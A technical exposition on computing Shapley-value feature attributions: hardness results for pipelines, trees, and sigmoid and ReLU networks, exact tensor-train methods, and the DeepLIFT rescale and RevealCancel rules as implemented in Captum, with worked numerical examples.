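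| Voting tree ensemble | NP-hard | #P-hard (independent, Markov), NP-hard (dataset) | #P-hard (independent, Markov), NP-hard (dataset) |
| Sigmoid network | Not polynomial unless P = NP | NP-hard (independent, Markov), not polynomial unless P = NP (dataset) | NP-hard (independent, Markov) |
| Recurrent ReLU network | coNP-hard | NP-hard (independent, Markov), coNP-hard (dataset) | NP-hard (independent, Markov) |

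The paper lists no result for the two networks' conditional values when a dataset is used. Its proofs assume that each feature takes finitely many values, but Marzouk and colleagues note that the results for trees and the hardness results for networks also hold for continuous features.

An interventional value over a dataset is an average of baseline values, so it can be computed in polynomial time whenever the baseline value can. A dataset can consist of a single row, so the interventional value is hard to compute whenever the baseline value is. We therefore only need to consider one baseline to determine whether a pipeline can be explained exactly in polynomial time against a list of them.

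Conditional values are hard to compute even for linear regression because the difficulty comes from the data. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that computing these values is intractable for trivial classifiers if the data follow a naive Bayes model, in which the features are independent within each hidden class. Even if a model only returns its first feature, we need the expected value of that feature given every coalition of the others.

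Van den Broeck and colleagues also proved that, with independent features, computing Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's expected output. One direction follows from efficiency, because subtracting the sum of the attributions from the explicand's output gives the expected output. If the model outputs only yes or no and every combination of binary features is equally likely, the expected output is the share of inputs that get a "yes". Computing it means counting those inputs, which is why #P appears in the table.

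### A linear model followed by one split

Suppose a lender approves every applicant with a score of at least $q$. The score is a sum of whole-number points, and the baseline applicant has a score of 0. Switching feature $j$ from the baseline's value to the explicand's adds $n_j$ points, where $n_j$ is never negative. With 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the value of a coalition is

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{j\in S} n_j \ge q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

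Game theorists call this a weighted majority game. Each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its total votes reach the quota $q$. A player is a *dummy* if joining a coalition never changes the outcome.

For example, suppose three features add 4, 4 and 1 points to a score. With a cutoff of 8, approval requires both larger features and the third never affects the outcome, so the Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Raising the cutoff to 9 makes all three features necessary, so each gets 1/3.

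In this game, switching a feature either leaves the output unchanged or raises it from 0 to 1. The Shapley value averages these effects with a positive weight on every coalition, so it is zero exactly when the feature is a dummy. Computing the Shapley value therefore also determines whether the feature is a dummy.

Deciding whether a feature's Shapley value is zero is coNP-complete for a model that adds up points and compares the total with a cutoff. This means that the problem is coNP-hard and that its "no" answers are quick to check. Marzouk and colleagues take this result from a 2011 paper by Freixas and colleagues, but the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals shows why it holds. If the list has a total of $2B$, each number can be the points for one feature. One more feature is worth 1 point, and the cutoff is $B+1$. The extra feature changes the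 decision only if the features already present add up to exactly $B$, which makes them one half of an equal split. Its Shapley value is therefore zero exactly when the list has no equal split.

Each component of this pipeline is easy to explain by itself. We already have a formula for the linear model's attributions, and the tree has only one input, the score, which receives the full attribution. But computing exact attributions for the original features is intractable once we join the two models. Marzouk and colleagues study single models, but the pipeline reproduces exactly the game they use in their proofs for networks.

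Whether exact computation is tractable depends on the order of the components. If one-split trees feed a linear model, the result is a weighted sum of trees, so the leaf formula gives exact values.

A non-dummy feature can still have a tiny Shapley value. Suppose one of 31 features changes the decision only when it joins one particular coalition of 15 others. Its Shapley value is then about 1 in 4.8 billion. Random sampling would almost certainly miss that coalition and return zero. The error matters little for explaining a loan decision, but it shows how much harder an exact answer can be to compute than a good approximation.

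### Scores with small whole numbers

Exact computation is hard only when the coefficients have many digits. If the coefficients are small whole numbers, many coalitions have the same total, and we can count them together using dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining solutions to smaller ones.

To compute the Shapley value of feature $i$, let $N(k,w)$ be the number of coalitions of $k$ other features whose points add up to $w$. We start with the empty coalition and bring in the other features one at a time. Each new feature $j$ either stays out of a coalition or joins it, so we update the table by

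$$N_{\text{new}}(k,w) = N_{\text{old}}(k,w) + N_{\text{old}}(k-1,\,w-n_j).$$

Let $g(w)$ be the second model's output for a score of $w$. With $m$ features in total, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k}\frac{k!\,(m-k-1)!}{m!}\sum_w N(k,w)\,\bigl[g(w+n_i)-g(w)\bigr].$$

The function $g$ can be any model of the score, including a deep tree or a neural network, because we only need its output at each possible total.

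With 30 features worth up to 100 points each, the table has roughly 90,000 entries. We can build it once for all 30 features and then reverse the update to remove each feature in turn. This gives all 30 attributions in fewer than 10 million simple operations per baseline, whereas evaluating every coalition would take more than a billion runs of the pipeline.

This does not contradict the hardness result, because polynomial time is measured relative to the number of digits in the coefficients, and a single 30-digit coefficient would require a table with about $10^{30}$ columns. For real-valued coefficients, we could round the points, but the attributions would then be exact only for the rounded model.

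The table also grows quickly if the second model takes several scores as input. Two scores with 3,000 possible values each have 9 million combinations, and ten have about $6 \times 10^{34}$. A neural network layer passes on many such scores at once.

### From the cutoff to a sigmoid

Marzouk and colleagues use the weighted majority game to prove that sigmoid networks are hard. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it can only approximate a cutoff. Their network is a single steep unit,

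$$f(x) = \sigma\!\left(2\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\Bigl(\sum_j n_j x_j - q + \tfrac12\Bigr)\right),$$

with all ones as the explicand and all zeros as the baseline. The points are whole numbers, so a coalition either reaches $q$ or misses it by at least 1. The output is at least $1-\varepsilon$ in the first case and at most $\varepsilon$ in the second.

If feature $i$ is a dummy, switching it never moves the output by more than $\varepsilon$, so its Shapley value is at most $\varepsilon$. If it is not a dummy, there is at least one coalition in which switching it raises the output by $1-2\varepsilon$ or more. The smallest weight of any coalition in the Shapley formula is $1/C$, where

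$$C = m\binom{m-1}{\lfloor (m-1)/2\rfloor}.$$

No switch lowers the output, so the feature's Shapley value is at least $(1-2\varepsilon)/C$. This bound exceeds $\varepsilon$ if $\varepsilon < 1/(C+2)$. We can then determine whether the feature is a dummy by comparing its Shapley value with $\varepsilon$.

The published proof contains a small error. It assumes the output rises by $1-\varepsilon$, although the values at both ends of the rise are approximate, and it sets $\varepsilon = 1/(C+1)$, which is slightly too large. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/(C+3)$ fixes the proof. Although $C$ grows exponentially with the number of features, the unit's weights depend only on $\log C$, so the unit's description stays short.

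A single sigmoid unit computes the same function as a logistic regression's probability output, so the proof also covers logistic regression. The linear formula still gives exact attributions for the log-odds, but exact attributions for the probability are intractable to compute in general, even with one baseline. Van den Broeck and colleagues had already shown that computing attributions for logistic regression is intractable when the features are independent.

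The same applies to the probability from a boosted tree classifier, because one-split trees can output the terms $n_j x_j$ and the sigmoid turns their sum into a probability.

Networks built from ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, z)$, can reproduce the cutoff exactly. The recurrent network in the proof reads the features in sequence, keeps a running total of the points and compares it with $q$ at the end. An ordinary network can do the same with two ReLU units. If $s$ is a whole-number score, then

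$$\max(0,\,s-q+1)-\max(0,\,s-q)$$

is 0 when $s$ is below $q$ and 1 otherwise. Exact attributions for a small ReLU network can therefore be as hard as those for the lending pipeline.

### Trees that vote

In a voting ensemble, each tree votes for a class and the majority wins. Marzouk and colleagues prove, by a reduction from 3-SAT, that computing baseline Shapley values for such an ensemble is NP-hard. 3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies all of its clauses, which have forms such as "$x_1$ or $x_4$ or not $x_7$".

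Let the formula have $n$ variables and $c$ clauses. The proof turns it into an ensemble as follows:

1. Use one binary feature for each variable and add an extra feature, $x_{n+1}$. The explicand is all ones and the baseline is all zeros, so every assignment of the variables corresponds to a coalition.
2. For each clause, build a small tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and $x_{n+1} = 1$, and 0 otherwise.
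3. Add $c-1$ trees that always vote 0.

The ensemble has $2c-1$ trees, so a majority requires $c$ votes. Only the $c$ clause trees can vote 1, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if every clause is true and $x_{n+1}=1$. Switching $x_{n+1}$ from 0 to 1 raises the output only when the other features satisfy the formula, and never lowers it. The Shapley value of $x_{n+1}$ is therefore positive exactly when the formula has a solution.

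A smaller example is the formula with clauses "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$", which is satisfied when exactly one variable is true. The ensemble has one tree for each clause and one tree that always votes 0. The extra feature $x_3$ changes the output if exactly one of the other two features has already switched. This happens in two of the six orders, so $x_3$ has a Shapley value of 1/3. The other two features get −1/6 each. The values sum to zero because the ensemble outputs 0 for both the explicand and the baseline. Detecting that $x_3$ matters therefore requires checking inputs that mix feature values from the two.

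The majority rule causes the difficulty, so a random forest that averages class probabilities instead stays on the easy side.

### Trees that feed a tree

If each split of a shallow tree tests either an original feature or the output of another single tree, we can rewrite the whole pipeline as one tree. We replace each split that tests a lower tree's output with a copy of that tree. Each leaf of the copy has a known output, so we can connect it to the branch that output would follow. The resulting tree splits only on original features, and the leaf formula gives its exact Shapley values.

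In the worked tree from the previous section, the output is 0 if the score $s$ is at most 2. If the score is higher, the output is 10 or 4, depending on $x_3$. Suppose $s$ comes from a lower tree that returns 3 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, returns 1 if only $x_1$ is, and returns 0 otherwise. The expanded tree tests $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$:

| Leaf | Conditions | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Credit to x₃ |
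|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 | 10/3 | 10/3 | 10/3 |
| 4 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −4/3 |
| 0 (two leaves) | x₁ = 0, or x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The explicand is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0), which give the same scores of 3 and 0 as before. But $x_3$ now receives 2, whereas it received 3 when we treated the score as a single input. Switching $x_3$ adds 6 to the output if the score has already risen above 2, and nothing otherwise. $x_3$ comes after the score in half of the orders when the score is one input, but after both $x_1$ and $x_2$ in only a third when they are separate inputs. Exact attributions for a component can therefore differ from exact attributions for the pipeline, even for an input that goes straight to the last component.

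If the top tree has depth $d$ and each lower tree has $L$ leaves, the expanded tree has at most about $L^d$ leaves, because a path can pass through up to $d$ lower trees. With 64 leaves per lower tree, that is 262,144 leaves for a top tree of depth 3 and about 69 billion for one of depth 6. The actual number is smaller if a path tests the same lower tree twice, because its output is already known the second time. A boosted ensemble of shallow top trees is manageable, because we can expand each tree separately and add the attributions.

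The expanded tree is an ordinary tree on the original features, so we can also use the algorithms that merge baselines, but they are not always faster. If the lower trees have depth 6 and the top tree has depth 3, the expanded tree can reach depth 18. At that depth, WOODELF-HD would be faster than the original algorithm only beyond about 5 million explicand-baseline pairs, based on the running times that Wettenstein and colleagues give and ignoring constant factors.

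The bound depends on the top tree being shallow. Without a limit on its depth, computing Shapley values for a tree fed by trees is NP-hard, which we can show by adapting the 3-SAT proof. For each clause, we build a lower tree with four leaves that outputs 1 if the clause is true. The top tree checks these outputs one after another, returns 0 at the first false clause, and finally checks $x_{n+1}$. For a formula with $c$ clauses, the top tree has only $c+2$ leaves, but the Shapley value of $x_{n+1}$ is positive exactly when the formula has a solution.

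The lower models also have to be single trees. Rewriting a sum of 100 trees with 64 leaves each as one tree might take $64^{100}$ leaves. A general shortcut is unlikely, because one-split trees can add up to the lending score, and a single split on that score is already hard.

### Models written as a chain of matrices

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, extend exact computation to a broader class of models. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so vectors and matrices are tensors with one and two. If every feature has finitely many values, we could store a model as a huge tensor with one entry for each possible input. A *tensor train* represents the same tensor as a chain of small arrays, one per feature. To get an output, we use each feature's value to select a matrix from its array and multiply the selected matrices:

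$$f(x) = G_1[x_1]\,G_2[x_2]\cdots G_m[x_m].$$

The first matrix has a single row and the last has a single column, so the product is one number. A linear model needs only 2 × 2 matrices in between, because they can carry a running total. For a tree, the matrices need at most one row and one column per leaf, to track which paths are still possible.

The method relies on *contraction*, which multiplies matching entries of two tensors and sums over a shared index, as in ordinary matrix multiplication. For the interventional value, the calculation has three steps:

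1. For each feature, construct a small tensor that works as a switch. It sends the explicand's value to the model if the feature is present and a value from the background distribution if it is absent. The background distribution must itself be a tensor train.
2. Write the Shapley weights as another tensor train. A coalition's weight depends only on its size, so this train mainly has to count the features that are present.
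3. Contract the model, distribution, switch and weight tensors for each feature into one array, and then contract the resulting chain.

The sum over "present" and "absent" takes place inside each feature's array, so we never have to list the $2^m$ coalitions.

With a single baseline, we can see how this works by using the participation probability from path-dependent TreeSHAP. Include each feature other than $i$ with probability $p$. Its expected matrix is

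$$\bar G_j(p) = (1-p)\,G_j[x^b_j] + p\,G_j[x^e_j].$$

The features enter independently, so the expected value of the matrix product is the product of the expected matrices. Averaging over $p$ gives

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \bar G_1(p)\cdots\bigl(G_i[x^e_i]-G_i[x^b_i]\bigr)\cdots\bar G_m(p)\,dp.$$

For the model $x_1x_2$, the matrices are just the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$. With the explicand (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the integral for $x_1$ is $\int_0^1 p\,dp = 1/2$, as before.

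The calculation also suits parallel hardware, because processors can multiply neighboring pairs of matrices at the same time. Each round halves the chain, so a chain of 1,000 features needs 10 rounds. Marzouk and colleagues prove that, with enough processors, the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. They extend this result to linear models, trees, summed ensembles and linear recurrent networks.

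The chain structure is essential for tractability, because tensor networks with arbitrary connections can represent any logical formula, and Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values for such networks is #P-hard. Even in a chain, the matrices must be small for exact computation to be tractable. The lending pipeline is a tensor train whose matrices have one row for each possible running total, so computation is fast when the points are small whole numbers and intractable when the coefficients have many digits.

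Models with product kernels have a similar structure. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and a product kernel, such as the widely used Gaussian kernel, multiplies one similarity factor per feature. If a model's output is a weighted sum of such products, we can apply the integral to each product separately and add the results. This also works for continuous features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter et al., 2026) lists product-kernel networks, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks among the models with exact algorithms.

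### Narrow binarized networks

Marzouk and colleagues apply tensor trains to *binarized neural networks*, in which all weights and unit outputs are −1 or +1. Each unit counts how many of its inputs match the signs of its weights and outputs +1 if the count reaches a threshold $R$ set by the unit's bias and normalization.

Computing Shapley values for such networks is NP-hard even when their depth (the number of layers) is limited to two, because a network of that depth can represent any formula of the kind used in the 3-SAT proof. If the width (the number of units per layer) is fixed instead, the computation takes polynomial time at any depth.

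Exact computation becomes intractable as the first hidden layer gets wider, for much the same reason as it does with several scores at once. Reading the features one by one requires a running count for every unit in that layer. Each count can stop at its threshold, so $W$ units have about $R^W$ combinations of counts, where $R$ is the largest threshold. Later layers depend only on the outputs of the layer before, so making the network deeper adds comparatively little work. Marzouk and colleagues give the time to convert the network into a tensor train as $R^W$ times a polynomial in the depth, the number of features and the number of values per feature.

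For a threshold of 10, $R^W$ is 10,000 with four units per layer and $10^{20}$ with twenty, so the exact method is practical only for very narrow networks, or for somewhat wider ones with very low thresholds. Most feature-extracting networks are far wider and have real-valued weights, so the result does not apply to them.

A narrow connection between two components does not by itself make exact computation tractable. The lending pipeline passes a single score from the linear model to the tree, but that score can have exponentially many values. In a binarized network, each connection has only two possible values, but having many units side by side makes exact computation difficult.

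## The rescale rule inside a neural network

Exact Shapley values take too much computation for most neural networks, so people approximate them. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced one of the fastest approximations, DeepLIFT, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It compares the network's internal values for the explicand with those for a baseline, then passes credit back from the output to the features. G-DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT for the neural networks in a pipeline, and its rule for passing credit between models generalizes DeepLIFT's rule for a single unit.

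### Two forward passes and one backward pass

A typical unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias, and then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. DeepLIFT handles the sum and the function separately. Each gets a *multiplier*, which is an attribution divided by the change in the input to which it belongs. With Δ for the explicand's value minus the baseline's, the calculation has five steps:

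1. Run the network on the baseline and on the explicand, and subtract to get Δ for every value inside it.
2. For a weighted sum $h = c + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the change is $\Delta h = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i$. Input $i$ gets $w_i\,\Delta x_i$, so its multiplier is the weight $w_i$. The bias cancels and gets no credit. This is the linear rule.
3. A nonlinear function $y = g(h)$ has only one input, which must get all of $\Delta y$. Its multiplier is therefore $\Delta y/\Delta h$. This is the rescale rule.
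4. Work backward from the output, multiplying the multipliers along each path and adding up the paths.
5. Multiply each feature's total multiplier by its own change, $\Delta x_i$.

Step 4 is the chain rule for multipliers. If features $x_i$ feed units $y_j$, which feed an output $z$, then

$$m_{x_i z} = \sum_j m_{x_i y_j}\, m_{y_j z}.$$

Ordinary derivatives combine in the same way, so a deep-learning library can do the calculation in one backward pass by replacing derivatives with multipliers.

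The chain rule preserves efficiency. The attributions sum to $\sum_i \Delta x_i \sum_j m_{x_i y_j} m_{y_j z}$. For each unit $j$, the terms $m_{x_i y_j}\Delta x_i$ add up to $\Delta y_j$, so the total is $\sum_j m_{y_j z}\,\Delta y_j = \Delta z$.

### Saturated units and very small changes

Shrikumar and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness of gradients. In the network $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, for example, the output rises with the sum of the features until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. The output is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the explicand (1, 1). At the explicand, however, a small change in either feature has no effect, so both gradients are zero and a method that relies on them gives neither feature any credit.

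The ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5. The weights before and after it are both −1, so their product is 1 and each feature gets an attribution of 0.5. The exact baseline Shapley values are also 0.5 each in this case.

Gradients can also change abruptly. A ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs zero until its input $x$ exceeds 10. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives $x$ an attribution of zero just below 10 and about 10 just above it, although the output barely changes. DeepLIFT's attribution equals the change in output, so it rises continuously from zero.

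The ratio $\Delta y/\Delta h$ is numerically unstable if $\Delta h$ is close to zero. As $\Delta h$ shrinks, the ratio approaches the derivative, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient instead. Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, does the same when $\Delta h$ is smaller in magnitude than a set tolerance. In their formula for pipelines, Chen and colleagues set the ratio to zero if the denominator is zero.

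Both conventions preserve efficiency, but they can give different attributions. Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$ and both features go from 0 to 3. The changes cancel, so the ReLU's input stays at 1. Using the gradient gives attributions of 3 and −3, and using zero gives 0 and 0. The exact Shapley values are 2 and −2.

### Separating inputs that pull in opposite directions

Cancellation can distort attributions even when the net change is not zero. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Take the baseline (0, 0) and the explicand (3, 2). The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. Feature $x_1$ gets 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and $x_2$ gets 2. But the exact values are 1 and 1, because the output stays at 0 until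 both features have switched from their baseline values to their explicand values.

Their remedy, the *RevealCancel* rule, splits the change in a unit's input into a positive part $\Delta h^+$ and a negative part $\Delta h^-$. It then averages the effect of each part over the two orders in which they can arrive. For a baseline input of $h^b$, the effect of the positive part is

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\bigl[g(h^b+\Delta h^+) - g(h^b)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[g(h^b+\Delta h^++\Delta h^-) - g(h^b+\Delta h^-)\bigr],$$

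and swapping the plus and minus signs in the superscripts gives $\Delta y^-$. The positive inputs have the multiplier $\Delta y^+/\Delta h^+$, and the negative inputs have $\Delta y^-/\Delta h^-$. In the minimum network, the positive part is 3 and the negative part is −2. Their effects on the ReLU's output are 2 and −1, and the final attributions are 1 and 1, as they should be.

Chen and colleagues describe Rescale and RevealCancel as partitions of a unit's inputs into $K$ groups, with $K=1$ for Rescale and $K=2$ for RevealCancel. Each rule treats a group as one player, computes its exact Shapley value, and divides that value among the group's inputs in proportion to $w_i\,\Delta x_i$. Using one group per input would make the result exact for that unit, but computation time grows exponentially with the number of groups.

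### A three-input example

For the single unit $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$, the ReLU's input and output are both 0 at the all-zeros baseline and both 1 at the explicand (2, 1, 2). The rescale rule replaces the ReLU with the straight line through these two points for every coalition.

| Features present | Input to the ReLU | Actual output | Output on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
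| x₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| x₁, x₂ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x₁, x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂, x₃ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The line is wrong for only two of the eight coalitions, but the effect on the attributions is large:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.33 | 0.83 | −1.17 | 1 |
| RevealCancel | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Rescale | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

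The rescale rule exaggerates the effect of $x_3$ because it assumes that $x_3$ can push the output below zero. It compensates by giving $x_1$ and $x_2$ more credit. RevealCancel puts $x_1$ and $x_2$ in one group, with a combined effect of 2, and $x_3$ in the other, with an effect of −1. It divides the effect of 2 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in proportion to the inputs, which happens to give the right attribution for $x_1$.

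All three sets of attributions sum to 1, the change in output. Satisfying efficiency therefore doesn't show that attributions are accurate, even for a single unit.

For a single unit, integrated gradients gives the same attributions as the rescale rule because the unit's average slope along the straight path from baseline to explicand is $\Delta y/\Delta h$. These attributions differ from the exact values because integrated gradients changes all the features together along one path, while the exact values average over the orders in which the features could switch one at a time.

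The example, one linear layer followed by one ReLU with one baseline, contradicts a claim in the taxonomy by Sarpong and Commey. They write that DeepSHAP's approximation is exact for linear models and for compositions of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline. The claim comes from a section on estimating Shapley values, where the summary table defines an exact method as one that recovers the Shapley value without sampling. The same table lists DeepSHAP as an approximation. The claim would be correct if "exact" meant only that the attributions have the right sum.

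Two ReLU units can reproduce the lender's cutoff, and DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass per baseline, so the hardness results also rule out the claim in general unless P equals NP. The rescale rule is still exact if every hybrid of explicand and baseline keeps each ReLU's input on the same side of zero, because the network is then linear over all those hybrids. Adding a bias of 10 to the example would meet this condition. Chen and colleagues guarantee exactness only for a series made entirely of linear models.

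### Splitting at a different point

In their 2019 workshop paper, Chen and colleagues compared the rules on the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+100)$. They set the baseline to zero and drew 100 explicands, with each feature a random whole number between −1,000 and 1,000. They also tried a modified rule, RevealCancel$^{\text{Mean}}$, which, judging by its name, splits the inputs at their mean contribution instead of at zero. Its mean absolute difference from the exact Shapley values was much smaller than that of rescale and modestly smaller than that of the original RevealCancel. Its running time grows in the same way as the original's.

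Two explicands from this range show where the gains come from:

| Method | (900, 200, −300, −500) | (−60, −60, −60, −420) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 650, 150, −200, −300 | −21.7, −21.7, −21.7, −35 |
| Rescale | 900, 200, −300, −500 | −10, −10, −10, −70 |
| RevealCancel, split at zero | 614, 136, −169, −281 | −10, −10, −10, −70 |
| RevealCancel, split at the mean | 614, 136, −169, −281 | −16.7, −16.7, −16.7, −50 |

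If the inputs' contributions have different signs, most of the improvement comes from simply having two groups. If they all have the same sign, splitting at zero leaves one group empty and RevealCancel reduces to rescale, while splitting at the mean still gives two groups. The experiment covers only one ReLU with four inputs, so it shows how well the rules approximate that unit but not how errors build up over many layers.

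### Choosing between the rules

Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules on full networks, but did not judge the results by their closeness to Shapley values. One network recognized handwritten MNIST digits with 99.2% accuracy. They used the attributions to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to erase so that one digit would look like another, such as an 8 like a 3. They measured how far the network's log-odds moved toward the new digit. RevealCancel did better than the gradient-based methods, and replacing it with rescale in various layers made the results worse.

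The other test used artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters, with short inserted patterns that bind one of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A network learned to detect each pattern and whether a sequence contained both. For the "both" output, rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern zero or negative credit. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. A unit that responds only when both patterns are present resembles the minimum network, so we would expect rescale to make this kind of error.

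In the convolutional layers, however, RevealCancel added noise, and rescale gave cleaner results. The paper's explanation is that a convolutional unit acts as a pattern detector, and if it doesn't fire, the activity below its threshold may mean nothing. Suppose a detector computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ and both features go from 0 to 3. Its output is zero before and after the change, so rescale gives neither feature any credit, while RevealCancel gives 1 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$.

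Those values are the exact Shapley values, because $x_1$ alone would have made the detector fire and $x_2$ prevented it. Anyone who uses rescale to suppress this noise is therefore choosing a different kind of explanation. That may be reasonable when looking for patterns in DNA, but a loan applicant may well want to know that one entry canceled out another.

Some software still lets users choose the rule. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the baseline as DeepLIFT's only crucial setting apart from the rule for nonlinear functions.

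### Different attributions for the same function

*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks with the same output for every input also have the same attributions. Exact Shapley values satisfy it because they depend only on the model's outputs. DeepLIFT uses the values inside the network, so it can violate it. For example, these two networks compute the same function:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x_1 - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),$$
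$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

$f$ and $g$ could differ only if $x_1$ is below 1, and then both return zero. For the baseline (0, 0) and the explicand (3, 1), the outer ReLU's input in $f$ goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. The attributions are 1.5 and −0.5, which are the exact values. In $g$, the ReLU around $x_1 - 1$ outputs 0 for the baseline and 2 for the explicand, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The attributions for $g$ are therefore 2 and −1.

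RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, but it isn't invariant either. In the three-input example, we can add a linear unit $u = x_2 - x_3$ and feed it to the ReLU along with $x_1$ without changing the function. Because $u$ changes by −1 overall, the rule now puts $x_2$ in the negative group with $x_3$, and the attributions change from (1.33, 0.67, −1.00) to (1.5, 0.5, −1.0).

Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT with the rescale rule as implementation invariant in one table, but in their main table of properties they mark this as conditional on the rule and architecture. The networks $f$ and $g$ show that the unqualified claim is wrong, even for networks of linear and ReLU layers.

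A bank that rewrote its network's code could therefore change the reasons it gives applicants without changing any decision. Chen and colleagues accept that their method does not guarantee implementation invariance. They recommend it for debugging and for finding scientific leads, especially with very large models. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running a method with such guarantees to completion or using an interpretable model, though they note that both may be infeasible if separate institutions own the models.

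One argument for the rescale rule comes from a study of methods that modify the backward pass. The study found that the attributions from many of these methods do not depend on the parameters of the network's later layers, but that DeepLIFT's do. Sarpong and Commey report a related test by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced trained weights with random ones. DeepLIFT's attributions changed substantially, as they should, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at each ReLU, did not.

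This is an advantage, because an explanation that ignores the later layers can't describe how the network reaches its prediction. But it doesn't answer the objection about invariance, since the attributions for $f$ and $g$ both depend on the outer ReLU and still differ. Sensitivity to the whole network is necessary, but a method can have it and give inaccurate attributions.

### What the software supports

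DeepLIFT's original rules cover weighted sums and functions with one input. Modern networks also multiply values together, normalize them and take their maximum. Shrikumar and colleagues did not settle how to handle maxima, and their digit network had no pooling layers. Software developers have since had to choose rules for these operations.

Captum's source code, as of June 2026, includes these:

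| Operation | Rule | Exact for the operation by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh, exponential and other one-input functions | Rescale | Yes |
| Product, quotient, minimum or maximum of two changing values | Average over the two orders | Yes |
| Matrix product with both factors changing | Multiply each factor's change by the average of the other factor's two values | Yes |
| Max pooling | All credit to the winning position | No |
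| Softmax | Split into subtraction, exponentials, a sum and a division | No |

**Max pooling** keeps the largest of several values. If the explicand's maximum is higher than the baseline's, Captum credits the whole increase to the position that holds the explicand's maximum. If the explicand's maximum is lower, Captum credits the whole decrease to the position that holds the baseline's maximum. For the values (3, 2) and a baseline of zeros, the attributions are 3 and 0. The exact Shapley values are 2 and 1, because the two positions share credit equally for the increase from 0 to 2, and the first position gets all the credit for the increase from 2 to 3.

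Captum gives 2 and 1 if the programmer uses the function for the maximum of two tensors, which has a different rule. The same calculation can therefore get different attributions depending on which PyTorch function the code calls. An exact rule for pooling would be practical to compute, since Lundberg and Lee showed in 2017 how to compute Shapley values for the maximum of $M$ inputs in time proportional to $M^2$.

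**Softmax** turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of the exponentials. Captum applies its existing rules to each step. The division rule treats the numerator and the sum as separate inputs, although the numerator is part of the sum. For example, when the scores go from (−1.10, −1.10, 0) to (0, 0, 0), the first probability rises from 0.20 to 0.33. The rules attribute 0.222 of this change to the first score and −0.089 to the second, whereas the exact Shapley values are 0.210 and −0.076.

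Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the scores that go into a final softmax rather than its outputs, because saturation can hide a feature's effect on the outputs. For example, if a sigmoid takes the sum of two features and only one of them goes from 0 to 100, that feature gets a credit of 0.5. If both do, each gets only 0.25, although each still adds 100 to the sum. Softmax depends only on differences between the classes' scores, so they also subtract each feature's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class.

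**Attention**, the central operation in transformer networks, multiplies "queries" by "keys" to get scores, applies softmax to the scores, and multiplies the resulting weights by "values". The matrix rule is exact for the scores, even in terms of the attention layer's own inputs, and the approximation begins with the softmax. The scores are exact because queries and keys are usually linear functions of those inputs, so each score is a sum of products of at most two of them, and the rule splits each product evenly between the orders.

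**Layer normalization** subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Captum has rules for the operations involved, including squares, reciprocal square roots and products, so it can handle the normalization step by step if the programmer writes it out in those operations. The resulting attributions are approximate, as with softmax, because each value also affects the mean and standard deviation. A built-in normalization layer combines all the steps in one call, so it needs a separate check.

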